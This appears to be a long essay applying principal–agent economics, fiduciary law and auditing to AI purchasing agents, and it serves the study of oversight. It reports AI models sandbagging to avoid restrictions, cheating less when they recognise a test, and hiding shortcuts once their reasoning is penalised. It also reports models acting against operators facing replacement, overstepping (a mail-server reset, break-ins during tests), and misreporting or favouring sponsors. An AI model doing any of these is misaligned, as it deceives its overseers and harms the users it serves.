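Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a reward can do harm even when it is based on a perfect measure. If the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest.

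Suppose a buyer spends n hours a week negotiating prices and q hours vetting suppliers, and his work is worth $100 × √(n × q) to the company. On a fixed salary he willingly works 40 hours and divides them as the company asks. With 20 hours on each task, his work is worth $2,000. The company then offers a bonus for savings, which it can measure, unlike vetting. The buyer now works 50 hours, all of them on negotiation, so his work is worth nothing.

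The best bonus in this example is zero. That result depends on both tasks being essential and equally tiring per hour. But the lesson applies more widely, because it explains why many employers pay salaries for jobs in which some of the output is easy to count. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work so that one employee negotiates prices for a bonus while another vets suppliers for a salary.

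Rewards can work very well when an employer can measure most of the job. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) studied Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In the mid-1990s it moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Output per worker rose by about 44%, while a given worker's pay rose by about 10%. About half of the increase in output came from the same people producing more. Much of the rest came from hiring faster installers and perhaps from keeping them longer, so the pay scheme also helped with hidden information.

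Safelite's work was unusually well suited to paying by output. Installed windscreens are easy to count, and the company could trace a bad installation to the worker, who had to redo it in his own time. A company can count the savings its buyer makes just as easily, but it may not learn for years that the buyer chose an unreliable supplier.

### Duties of loyalty and care

Agency law forbids disloyalty rather than relying on rewards to make agents loyal. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) summarises the duties in the American Law Institute's restatement. An agent must act solely for the principal, take no secret profit, and keep the principal's information confidential. It must also report facts the principal would want to know, follow lawful instructions, and act with the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances.

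If a company's buyer takes a secret $2,000 commission from a supplier whose bolts were the cheapest anyway, the company has no loss to be compensated for. The duty of loyalty still requires him to hand over the $2,000. English courts have long applied this rule strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hold it for the child, even though the child could not otherwise have obtained it.

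The duty of care concerns an agent's conduct, not the results. A miner who works competently but finds nothing has met it, although he earns no bonus. Agents are therefore not liable for bad luck, but somebody has to establish afterwards what the agent did, and the mine owner cannot observe the miner's work.

The law imposes these duties even though they are hard to enforce. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, according to whom one mark of a fiduciary relationship is that monitoring would cost the principal too much. But if the company discovers only one secret commission in five, a buyer who would lose only the commission if caught can expect to keep $1,600 of every $2,000. The duty works better when he could also lose his job and reputation, or would be ashamed to take the money.

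### Contract terms or a distinct obligation

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are ordinary contract terms. On this view, the law fills gaps in the contract with the terms the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over them. This explains why a principal can agree to a conflict of interest. It can also explain why the buyer must give up a commission that did no harm, since a company that expects to catch few bribes would want a penalty that does not depend on proving a loss.

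Other scholars regard loyalty as a distinct obligation that arises when one person takes control of another's interests. A supplier who breaks a contract can sometimes pay compensation and owe nothing more, but a trustee who secretly buys the trust's property wrongs the beneficiary even if he pays a fair price. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, does not try to settle the dispute, but he builds on the view that these duties go beyond the written terms. He also notes that courts may hold someone to an implied undertaking even if the contract disclaims it.

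If the duty of loyalty is a default term, an AI vendor can remove it with a clause in its terms of service. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* reports that, under standard consumer terms for AI, vendors generally do not assume fiduciary duties and users bear the risk of relying on the output. But even on Easterbrook and Fischel's account, such a clause is weak evidence of what users would have accepted in a real negotiation, because hardly anyone negotiates terms of service.

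### Agents who want to do well

Management researchers have questioned whether agents need so much discouragement from cheating. In 1991, Lex Donaldson and James Davis proposed stewardship theory as an alternative to the economists' account. They argued that many managers identify with their organisation and take satisfaction in doing the job well. Such managers do best with more authority and fewer controls, and close supervision can weaken their motivation.

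Donaldson and Davis found that American companies gave shareholders better returns when the chief executive also chaired the board. Agency theory predicts the opposite, because the arrangement removes a check on the chief executive. The finding supports stewardship theory only weakly, since boards may reward successful chief executives with the chairmanship.

The theory also leaves the principal with a problem of hidden information. Suppose trusting a loyal buyer is worth $100,000 a year to a company, and trusting a disloyal one costs it $50,000. Under close control, a loyal buyer is worth $60,000 and a disloyal one $40,000. The company should trust the buyer only if it is at least 69% sure that he is loyal, but it can't find out by asking him, because a disloyal buyer will also claim to love the company.

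With an AI agent, close control probably carries no such loss of motivation.

### Whether an AI agent has anything to reward

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter them. Agency law gives people a self-interested reason to be loyal, but software has no similar self-interest for the law to use. Kolt (2026) also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In an earlier version of the article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he wrote that it is unclear how anyone could impose a fine or social disapproval on an AI agent.

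But an agent's behaviour can respond to rewards even if nothing matters to it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. An AI agent's "preferences" can be understood as whatever its training reinforced, or as a convenient name for a stable pattern in its choices. They cite tests in which GPT models often chose consistently enough for the second description to fit, although they acknowledge that measured preferences can change with the prompt.

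Selection can also produce disloyal behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose developers retrain a model whenever they catch it cutting corners. Versions that cut corners only where nobody looks will escape retraining, whether or not any of them can tell when someone is looking. Rauba and colleagues go further and argue that AI agents can acquire goals of their own. They rely partly on simulations in which models facing replacement acted against their operators. The simulations were designed to create that conflict, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary work.

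The two sides are partly describing rewards given at different times. Promising a bonus for next month's savings to a purchasing agent that has already been trained gives it nothing it can use. Rewards during training can shape a model's behaviour even if it does not want them, and the calculation from the mine applies to them with little change. Suppose a developer gives a model w points for a successful search and deducts 10 for the computing time that a thorough search uses. If thoroughness raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3, training will favour it only when w exceeds 30.

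However, the purchasing company usually does not train the agent, and the vendor that trains it may reward something else. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's vendor has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The AI agent may have no stake in the deal, but it still serves the vendor at the user's expense.

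### Doubts about applying the economics

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that anyone who expects AI agents to cause radically worse agency failures should explain why these agents differ from those in the many cases economists have studied. This is reasonable, but the existing models don't justify much confidence that the failures won't be radically worse.

Their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Suppose an idle miner finds gold 60% of the time instead of a third of the time, and everything else about the mine stays the same. The smallest bonus that works rises from $30 to $150, and the miner's rent rises from $10 to $90. The owner can now expect $1,400 whether or not she offers the bonus. A small rent in one model is therefore weak evidence about the rent in another, and economists have no general figure to apply to AI agents.

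The models also usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the miner can spend $5 on gold dust and scatter it in the mine, and the owner has not thought of this. With a $30 bonus, the miner gains $25 by faking a find and only $10 by working hard. The bonus that solved the original problem now rewards fraud, much as a poorly chosen target can lead to specification gaming. Adding the fraud to the model would be easy, but only after somebody had thought of it. The most worrying cases involve harmful actions that no principal foresaw, and nobody can use a model to work out how likely those are.

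Economists have written very few models in which the principal understands less than the agent. They also tend to assume that courts will enforce any contract the parties sign. That assumption is reasonable for a purchasing agent its owner can switch off, but it would fail for a system powerful enough to resist.

The absence of wages is a less serious objection to applying principal–agent theory. An economic model can replace money with computing time or anything else that affects the agent's choices, and the delegation models behind spending caps include no payments. The theory is therefore a better guide to how a reward can go wrong than to how much the principal will lose.

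### Ability that an agent can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues try to extend the theory to agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. The company first tests the agent, then uses the results to decide what the agent may do or how to reward it. Their central assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. For example, an agent that knows German can fail a German test on purpose, but one that doesn't know German cannot pass it.

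The company needs a rule that makes it worthwhile for the agent both to reveal what it is and to follow instructions afterwards. The company has to consider the two together, because an agent might deliberately fail a test to get looser limits and then exploit them.

Their main example adds ability, meaning the largest order the agent can arrange, to the earlier problem of capping the orders of an agent that always wants too many units. As before, the best cap for a known bias is 100 units minus the bias, or now the agent's own maximum if that is lower. Two possible situations are:

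| | Less able agent | More able agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Abler agents are less biased** | Can order 70, wants 40 extra: best cap 60 | Can order 100, wants 10 extra: best cap 90 |
| **Abler agents are more biased** | Can order 80, wants 10 extra: best cap 80 | Can order 100, wants 40 extra: best cap 60 |

When abler agents are less biased, the company can offer a cap of 90 to any agent that passes a hard test and 60 to any that fails. Both agents want the higher cap, so the abler one passes, but the less able one cannot. The test therefore also identifies the more biased agent, and the company does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

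When abler agents are more biased, the company would like to give a cap of 60 to an agent that passes and 80 to one that fails. The abler agent will then fail on purpose. If both agents are equally likely, the company does best to ignore the test and set a single cap of about 71. Its expected loss, on the scale used earlier for caps, is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if it knew which agent it had. With separate caps of 60 and 80, the loss would be 0.049, so in this case using a test that the agent can exploit is worse than using no test.

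Bergemann and colleagues prove that a test can achieve the full-information result exactly when the ideal cap never falls as ability rises. If bias always rises with ability, the test is no better than a single cap. If agents of middling ability are the most biased, the company can group some of them under one cap and still set a looser cap for agents that prove very able.

Several leading AI developers have policies that require stricter safeguards for more capable models. Such policies make sense when capability is itself dangerous, but they can give a model that responds to incentives a reason to score badly. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A developer cannot use their analysis to determine which row of the table applies to its situation, because nobody has established whether more capable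 models are generally more or less biased.

The assumption that agents cannot fake ability also has exceptions. A model that was trained on a test's answers can pass without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. The company would then loosen the limits on the agent without evidence that it has the skill.

Tests of intentions are weaker than tests of ability because any agent can give the answers a well-behaved one would give. Suppose all agents are equally able, but an agent's bias is equally likely to be 5 or 35 units. If the company knew that the bias was exactly 20, the average, the best cap would be 80. Bergemann and colleagues show that when the bias is uncertain, the best cap on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1 − √(m² + v), where m is the average bias and v its variance, provided no possible bias exceeds that cap. Here the formula gives 0.75, or 75 units. Uncertainty about the agent's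 bias therefore reduces its discretion even when the average bias is unchanged.

### Rewards that cost nothing to pay

A miner's bonus comes out of the owner's profit, but a developer can raise a reward in training without paying anybody, because the reward is only a number. If the mine owner could motivate the miner with free points, she would keep the full $1,500.

Bergemann and colleagues show how powerful free rewards could be when agents know something about each other. Their example, applied to purchasing, has two agents. Demand for a part is high in half of all months, and in those months both agents see a warning of high demand. In the other months only one agent, chosen with equal probability, sees a warning. Each agent always prefers a large order, but the company wants large orders only when demand is high.

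An agent that sees the warning should believe there is a 2/3 chance that the other saw it too. An agent that does not see it can be sure that the other did. The company scores each agent's report by how well the belief that goes with it predicts the other agent's report:

- An agent that saw the warning expects a score of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for denying it.
- An agent that did not see it expects 1 for the truth and 7/9 for a lie.

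In either case, an agent earns 2/9 more by reporting honestly. The company then adds a reward that cancels each agent's preference for large orders, and forbids any order that does not fit the two reports. In more complicated cases, an agent might gain more from lying than it loses on the score, but the company can multiply the scores until the agent gains more from honesty.

The company must know what each kind of agent would believe about the other, which is hard to know about an opaque system. The proof also shows only that honesty is one stable outcome, and does not rule out others in which the agents coordinate on false reports.

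Free rewards do not solve the measurement problem either. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that rewards are futile if the evaluator can measure neither the agent's action nor the circumstances in which it acted. If the evaluator can measure savings but not the vetting of suppliers, a larger reward for savings makes the multitask problem worse. Rewarding a measure can also make it uninformative. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. In the mine, the drill log stayed informative because the miner could not alter it.

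### Fiduciary duties for software

Cheong and colleagues argue that current AI agents fail four of the duties that human agents owe:

- **Loyalty:** in tests they cite, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- **Disclosure:** an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names when they were still in its working context. Agents also cannot forecast their own costs well, and the computing used on one coding task varied by up to 30 times between runs.
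- **Care:** an agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email. No profession of AI agents exists whose normal practice could tell a court what a careful agent would have done.
- **Obedience:** agents miss lawful instructions, follow harmful ones, and have difficulty telling their principal from an impostor. In one case a false display name was enough to obtain an administrator's access.

Human agents break these duties too, so failures alone do not show that the duties are unsuitable. Some of the examples also show poor reliability, which may improve as models do. The more lasting objection concerns enforcement, since a duty does not change how software behaves unless somebody builds the required behaviour into it.

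Cheong and colleagues add that undivided loyalty to a user could be dangerous, because it would mean ignoring the provider's safety rules. Human agents also owe only limited loyalty and need not obey unlawful instructions. *Loyal Agents* (2026) similarly describes training agents to protect information that their principal may legitimately keep private, but to put truthfulness and legal duties to disclose first.

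According to Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They would avoid the question of intent by judging these systems against objective standards, including fiduciary standards when the systems do a fiduciary's work. The duty of care already works this way, because it compares conduct with what a reasonable agent would have done.

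Lange places the duties on the developer instead. Developers control how an assistant behaves, and users cannot inspect that control but come to rely on the assistant over months of use. He argues that when a developer also designs the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, the developer has undertaken to act for the user. The developer then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can break those duties even if the user suffers no harm. For example, a developer that trains an assistant to maximise the time people spend with it may have a conflict of interest before anyone is worse off. His argument is strongest for companions and personal advisers, and weaker for a company with its own lawyers because it can protect itself better.

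Similar proposals have reached legislators. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that developers and deployers should owe a duty of loyalty. According to Forkast, the brief argues that requiring disclosure would not protect users because they often cannot see an agent's conflicts of interest. Forkast also reports that Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released in June 2026, proposes fiduciary-style duties that users could not waive. Such a rule would be hard to explain if loyalty were only a default term that the parties could remove.

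The main objection dates from earlier proposals to impose fiduciary duties on online platforms. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its managers must also serve shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) recounts Andrew Tuch's reply that fiduciaries often owe duties to several principals, and that the objection confuses the firm's duties with its managers'. His reply shows that the law can accommodate both duties, but a vendor is still tempted to exploit its users, and the temptation grows with the money it can earn from sellers.

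The purchasing company can reduce that temptation with a contract that forbids the vendor to accept payments from suppliers, requires it to hand over any it receives, and lets the company inspect its accounts. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes such an arrangement as a middle course between a vendor that accepts full fiduciary duties and one that supplies a tool and leaves every risk with the user. It also suggests that some vendors may accept the stricter duties voluntarily, because customers will prefer an agent they can trust.

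## Checking the work after it is done

A contract that forbids an AI vendor from taking money from suppliers protects the purchasing company only if somebody checks the vendor's accounts. Bonuses and legal duties depend on checking too, because someone has to find out what the agent did before paying or blaming anyone. Reviewing every order is worthwhile only when mistakes are expensive enough, so the company has to choose which work to check.

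### Checking the claims that excuse the agent

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Robert Townsend (1979) studied a principal who must pay to find out the truth. Suppose an investor puts $300 into a trader's venture that will earn anything from $0 to $1,000, every amount equally likely. Only the trader sees what it earns, but the investor can pay $50 to inspect the books.

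If the two agree to share the earnings, the trader has a reason to understate them, so the investor has to inspect every time. She needs a 70% share to break even, because she collects $350 on average and spends $50 on the inspection. The trader keeps $150 on average.

The trader and investor do better with a fixed payment of $400. If the trader pays it, the investor doesn't inspect. If the trader says he can't, the investor inspects the books and takes whatever the venture earned, so a trader who earned $700 would lose all of it by claiming to have earned $100. The investor now inspects only 40% of the time and still breaks even. The $30 saved on inspections goes to the trader, who keeps $180 on average.

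This contract is an ordinary loan, and Townsend's model helped economists explain why investors so often lend money instead of sharing profits. The model also suggests that if the agent reports paying an unapproved supplier 30% more because no approved one had stock, the purchasing company should check that report first.

However, the trader never claims that a bad year was good, because that would cost him $400. An AI agent loses nothing by reporting that everything went well, so the company also has to check some of the orders that look routine.

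### Random audits

Townsend noted that checking at random can be cheaper than checking every suspicious claim. Suppose an agent gains g by cheating, an audit takes place with probability p, and an agent who is caught pays a penalty F. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average gains and losses, has no reason to cheat if

p × F ≥ g.

If a human buyer can gain $100 by cheating on an order and the penalty is $1,000, the company needs to audit 10% of orders to deter him. With a penalty of $10,000, it needs to audit only 1%. Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that heavy fines can replace expensive enforcement. But the buyer cannot pay more than he owns, and few people would accept a ruinous fine for a small wrong. The required rate also rises if audits miss some cheating. If they catch only half of it, the company has to audit 20% of orders when the penalty is $1,000.

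The buyer must also be unable to predict which orders will be audited. If the company checks every order placed on the first three days of the month, it audits about 10% of orders, but the buyer can cheat safely from the fourth day on.

### When the agent cannot pay a fine

An AI agent owns nothing, so F is zero. If its training has favoured a shortcut, no audit rate will deter it from taking that shortcut, and even checking every order afterwards would only reveal what it had done.

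A small audit does much less to prevent an AI agent's mistakes than a human's cheating, because the agent has no reason to take more care. Auditing 10% of a human buyer's orders can prevent nearly all his cheating, including on the 90% that nobody checks. The purchasing company's AI agent makes about 30 mistakes a month. If the company audits 10% of the agent's orders and its reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes in them, it will find two or three and miss the other 27 or so.

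The company can instead fine the vendor that supplies the agent. Suppose the vendor saves 5 cents in computing on each order if its agent reads three quotes instead of forty. If the vendor owes $20 for every proven case, auditing one order in 400 is enough to cancel the saving. But the company has to prove each case, and the only record of which quotes the agent read may be a log that the vendor keeps.

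Developers can also deduct points during training, but that discourages only the shortcuts that the checker catches.

A trained model may also consider the chance of detection when there is no fine. OpenAI published the written reasoning of a model that had been told not to write code. The model considered writing it anyway and noted that there was no penalty, but decided to obey after reasoning that the user would be able to see the code run. One such passage does not show how often this happens, and a model that obeys for that reason may disobey when it expects nobody to see.

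### Two field experiments

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken's team told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly check their projects. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the spending each village reported.

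The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to about 19%. In other villages, Olken encouraged residents to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average.

The inequality predicts no theft when an audit is certain and the penalty exceeds the gain. Theft continued partly because an audit did not make punishment certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as missing paperwork, which seldom led to prosecution. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, so they may have replaced some of the stolen cash with benefits the auditors did not count.

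Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied teacher absence in *Incentives Work* (2012). A charity ran one-teacher schools in rural India that were hard for supervisors to visit. In about half of 113 schools, chosen at random, the teacher received a camera that stamped each photograph with the date and time. A pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of every school day. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. The other teachers earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and knew that the charity could dismiss them for repeated absence.

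Teachers were absent 21% of the time in the schools with cameras and 42% in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools also scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Duflo and her colleagues attribute the change in attendance mainly to the pay rule rather than to the feeling of being watched. Teachers who had already missed too many days to earn extra pay that month came less often in its last days, then returned when a new month began.

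A related project with nurses shows that recording attendance stops improving it when absences no longer have consequences. Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster reported in 2008 that time-stamping machines and pay deductions improved nurses' attendance at first. Local health officials then began excusing absences, and after 16 months the monitored nurses came to work no more often than unmonitored nurses.

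A complete log of a purchasing agent's work is similarly useless if nobody changes the agent's instructions, its permissions or the vendor's fee after reading it.

### How many orders to sample

The company can also use random samples to estimate how often its agent makes mistakes. Suppose it checks n randomly chosen orders and finds no mistakes. If the true mistake rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the company finds no mistakes in 300 orders, it can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Statisticians often use 3/n to approximate the 95% upper limit for a sample with no mistakes.

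| Mistake rate to rule out | Clean orders needed | Time needed if the company checks all 1,000 orders a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 100 | 3 days |
| 1% | about 300 | 9 days |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 3 months |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 25 years |

The number of orders the company needs to check depends very little on how many the agent places. To draw a conclusion about a whole year, the company can check 300 of the agent's 12,000 orders, or 25 a month. But it won't have an answer until the end of the year, and if the vendor updates the model in June, the sample will mix two different agents.

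A sample with a mistake in it is still useful. If the company finds exactly one mistake, it needs a sample of about 470 orders to support the claim that the mistake rate is below 1%. If it finds nine mistakes in 300 orders, the rate is probably between 1.4% and 5.6%.

All these figures hold only if the reviewer notices every mistake. If she catches 80% of them, 300 clean reviews support only the conclusion that the mistake rate is below 1.25%. If she catches only 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the same reviews support only a rate below about 7%, which is more than twice the rate the company started with.

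The sample must also come from a complete list. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the purchasing agent chooses which orders to send for review, a clean result shows only that those orders were clean. The company should draw its sample from the bank's list of payments.

### Rare disasters and agents that recognise a test

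Sampling orders at random gives a $50 order for washers the same chance of being checked as a $5,000 order for steel. Financial auditors often sample dollars instead of transactions, which makes the steel order 100 times as likely to be checked. The company can also check every change to a supplier's bank details, because there are few of them and one fraudulent change could cost more than a year of small mistakes.

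For the rarest and most serious events, a targeted search works better than a sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. While gathering material for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, it found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

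If each case took up one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. But a filter finds only the kinds of harm its designers thought of, and the first search failed because the company was wrong about which tests had internet access. Searching afterwards also cannot undo a break-in. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that a reviewer has no real control if she receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that mattered.

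Sampling also fails when the agent behaves differently under examination. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, cheating in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single artificial task.

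If the result holds more widely, a test could make an agent look about five times as honest as it is. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Some of that improvement might come from models recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

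The purchasing company can avoid much of this problem by sampling real orders after the agent has placed them, because the agent then has no test to recognise. The agent could still learn which kinds of orders the company usually checks, so the sample should include every kind.

### Whether to believe an agent's report

Reading the agent's own report is the easiest check, but it can fail even when every sentence is true. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of dishonesty in a simulated firm where AI traders report to a manager who never sees what they did: misreporting, in which a trader states a position it does not hold, and withholding, in which it keeps back a signal that would have helped the firm. The manager could uncover misreporting by comparing the report with the trader's trading account, but the account would not reveal a withheld signal.

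A report can also serve the wrong person without hiding anything. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found that AI models' advice leaned towards options that would earn a bonus for the chief executive they reported to. In one trial, the model worked out in its reasoning that cancelling a research programme would save $75,000 and raise operating income just past the target that earned the executive $250,000. In such cases a model may openly cite the bonus as a business reason, when a careful adviser would call it a conflict of interest. A reviewer looking for false statements would find none, and would learn more by asking the same question with the bonus removed and comparing the answers.

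An agent's stated confidence is also hard to trust. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task, whatever the outcome, so only concern for its reputation keeps it from exaggerating. The user can check whether the agent's confidence was justified only for the tasks she delegates.

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of how it did a task, but it can leave things out. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that a model that read another model's reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave models test questions that included hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

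Penalizing a model's written reasoning can make it a less reliable record of what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

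If those signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the model had become more honest. The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

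### Records and the duty to account

The law specifies what an agent must record. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, an agent must keep the principal's property separate from other people's, and must keep and present accounts of money received or paid on the principal's behalf. If a human buyer spent $400,000 in a month and has records for only $390,000, he has to explain the other $10,000, even if the company has not proved that he stole it.

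Courts often resolve doubts against the person who should have produced the evidence, because people could otherwise profit by failing to produce it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they had been of the finest quality.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly proposes that outside auditors of AI be able to report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company cannot pass an audit by withholding information. An AI agent cannot owe a debt for missing records, but its vendor can, so the company using the agent could agree with the vendor that any order without a complete log counts as a mistake.

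Engineers use trace checking to compare a record with a specification. A program reads the log event by event and reports whether each rule held. Take the rule that a manager must approve any order above $5,000 before the agent places it, and this log:

- 09:00: manager approves order 17
- 09:05: agent places order 17 for $5,800
- 14:00: agent places order 18 for $7,200

The program passes order 17 and flags order 18. Unlike a monitor that blocks actions as they occur, it can wait for later events, such as a delivery. It can also compare several runs. To test whether orders reveal the company's confidential budget, an engineer can replay the same quotes with a different budget and see whether the orders change.

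*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out what a record must contain to show that an agent followed a policy. The auditor needs the version of the policy that was in force and every field that the rule refers to. If a field is missing, the result is "undecidable". Some rules, such as one against disclosing identifying information, depend on meaning, so a simple check of fields can't settle them. The fields also can't reveal an event that was never recorded. An agent that keeps its own log can leave out an order, so the company should compare the log with records that the agent can't alter, such as bank statements.

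Even a complete log of decisions may not explain them. Han uses the term "Verifiability Gap" for the shortfall between the evidence an auditor needs and the evidence a company has kept. Recording which version of the model made a decision does not close the gap, because the decision also depended on the data and on what other tools returned that day. So the purchasing company should save each quote as the agent received it, because the supplier's website will soon show a different price.

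### Learning from what went wrong

Principals use audits and accounts to find fault, but they also need to know what to change. The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s for this purpose. After an exercise, soldiers and officers discuss what they intended, what happened, why the two differed, and what to do next time. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined data from 46 samples and estimated that such reviews improve performance by 20% to 25% on average.

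People will speak openly in such a review only if it is fairly safe to do so, so the Army keeps it separate from the grading of individuals. Similarly, in American aviation since 1976, pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a system run by NASA have usually escaped a penalty for it. Google's training run showed much the same effect in software, where a penalty that fell on admissions made them less frequent.

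Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how to keep both the deterrent and the honest reports. Suppose the vendor owes $20 for each mistake the company discovers, and the company discovers a quarter of them. Hiding a mistake then costs the vendor $5 on average. If the company charges $4 for each mistake the vendor reports first, the vendor saves money by reporting them all, and it still has nearly as much reason to prevent them. This works only for mistakes the vendor knows about.

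A soldier remembers the discussion, but an AI agent may start its next task with no record of it, so the company has to turn each lesson into a changed instruction, limit or stored note. It also has to find out what went wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. If the agent paid a fraudulent supplier, the company may never have mentioned new suppliers (specification), the software may have applied the rule wrongly (translation), the agent may have ignored the rule (compliance), or a reviewer may have overlooked earlier payments of the same kind (inspection). A longer instruction would fix only the failure of specification.

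### How well people review AI work

Reviewers find many more errors when they can see how the agent worked. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that does scientific research and keeps a trace of each step. The experimenters planted errors in one of its reports and asked two groups of people to find them. People who had only the report and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. People who could also question an AI auditor connected to the trace found an average of 3.50.

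The first group still reported 5.25 problems each, so almost none of these were planted errors. They may have found other real faults, but an employer who judged them by the number of problems they reported would have thought them fairly thorough. The system's developers also learned from the trace that an earlier version had downloaded the test data after they had told it not to.

More often, reviewers have a finished answer and a reason to hurry. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement.

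The way an employer sets up the job also affects how well people check an AI's work. *Bias in the loop* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Those who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because flagging meant extra work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. When an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less often and did worse. If a purchasing manager praises reviewers for overruling the agent, they may overrule it more often and make the orders worse.

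Reviewers may also become less effective as agents improve. In a 2005 experiment on searching images, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Similarly, if an agent's mistake rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, its reviewer may miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

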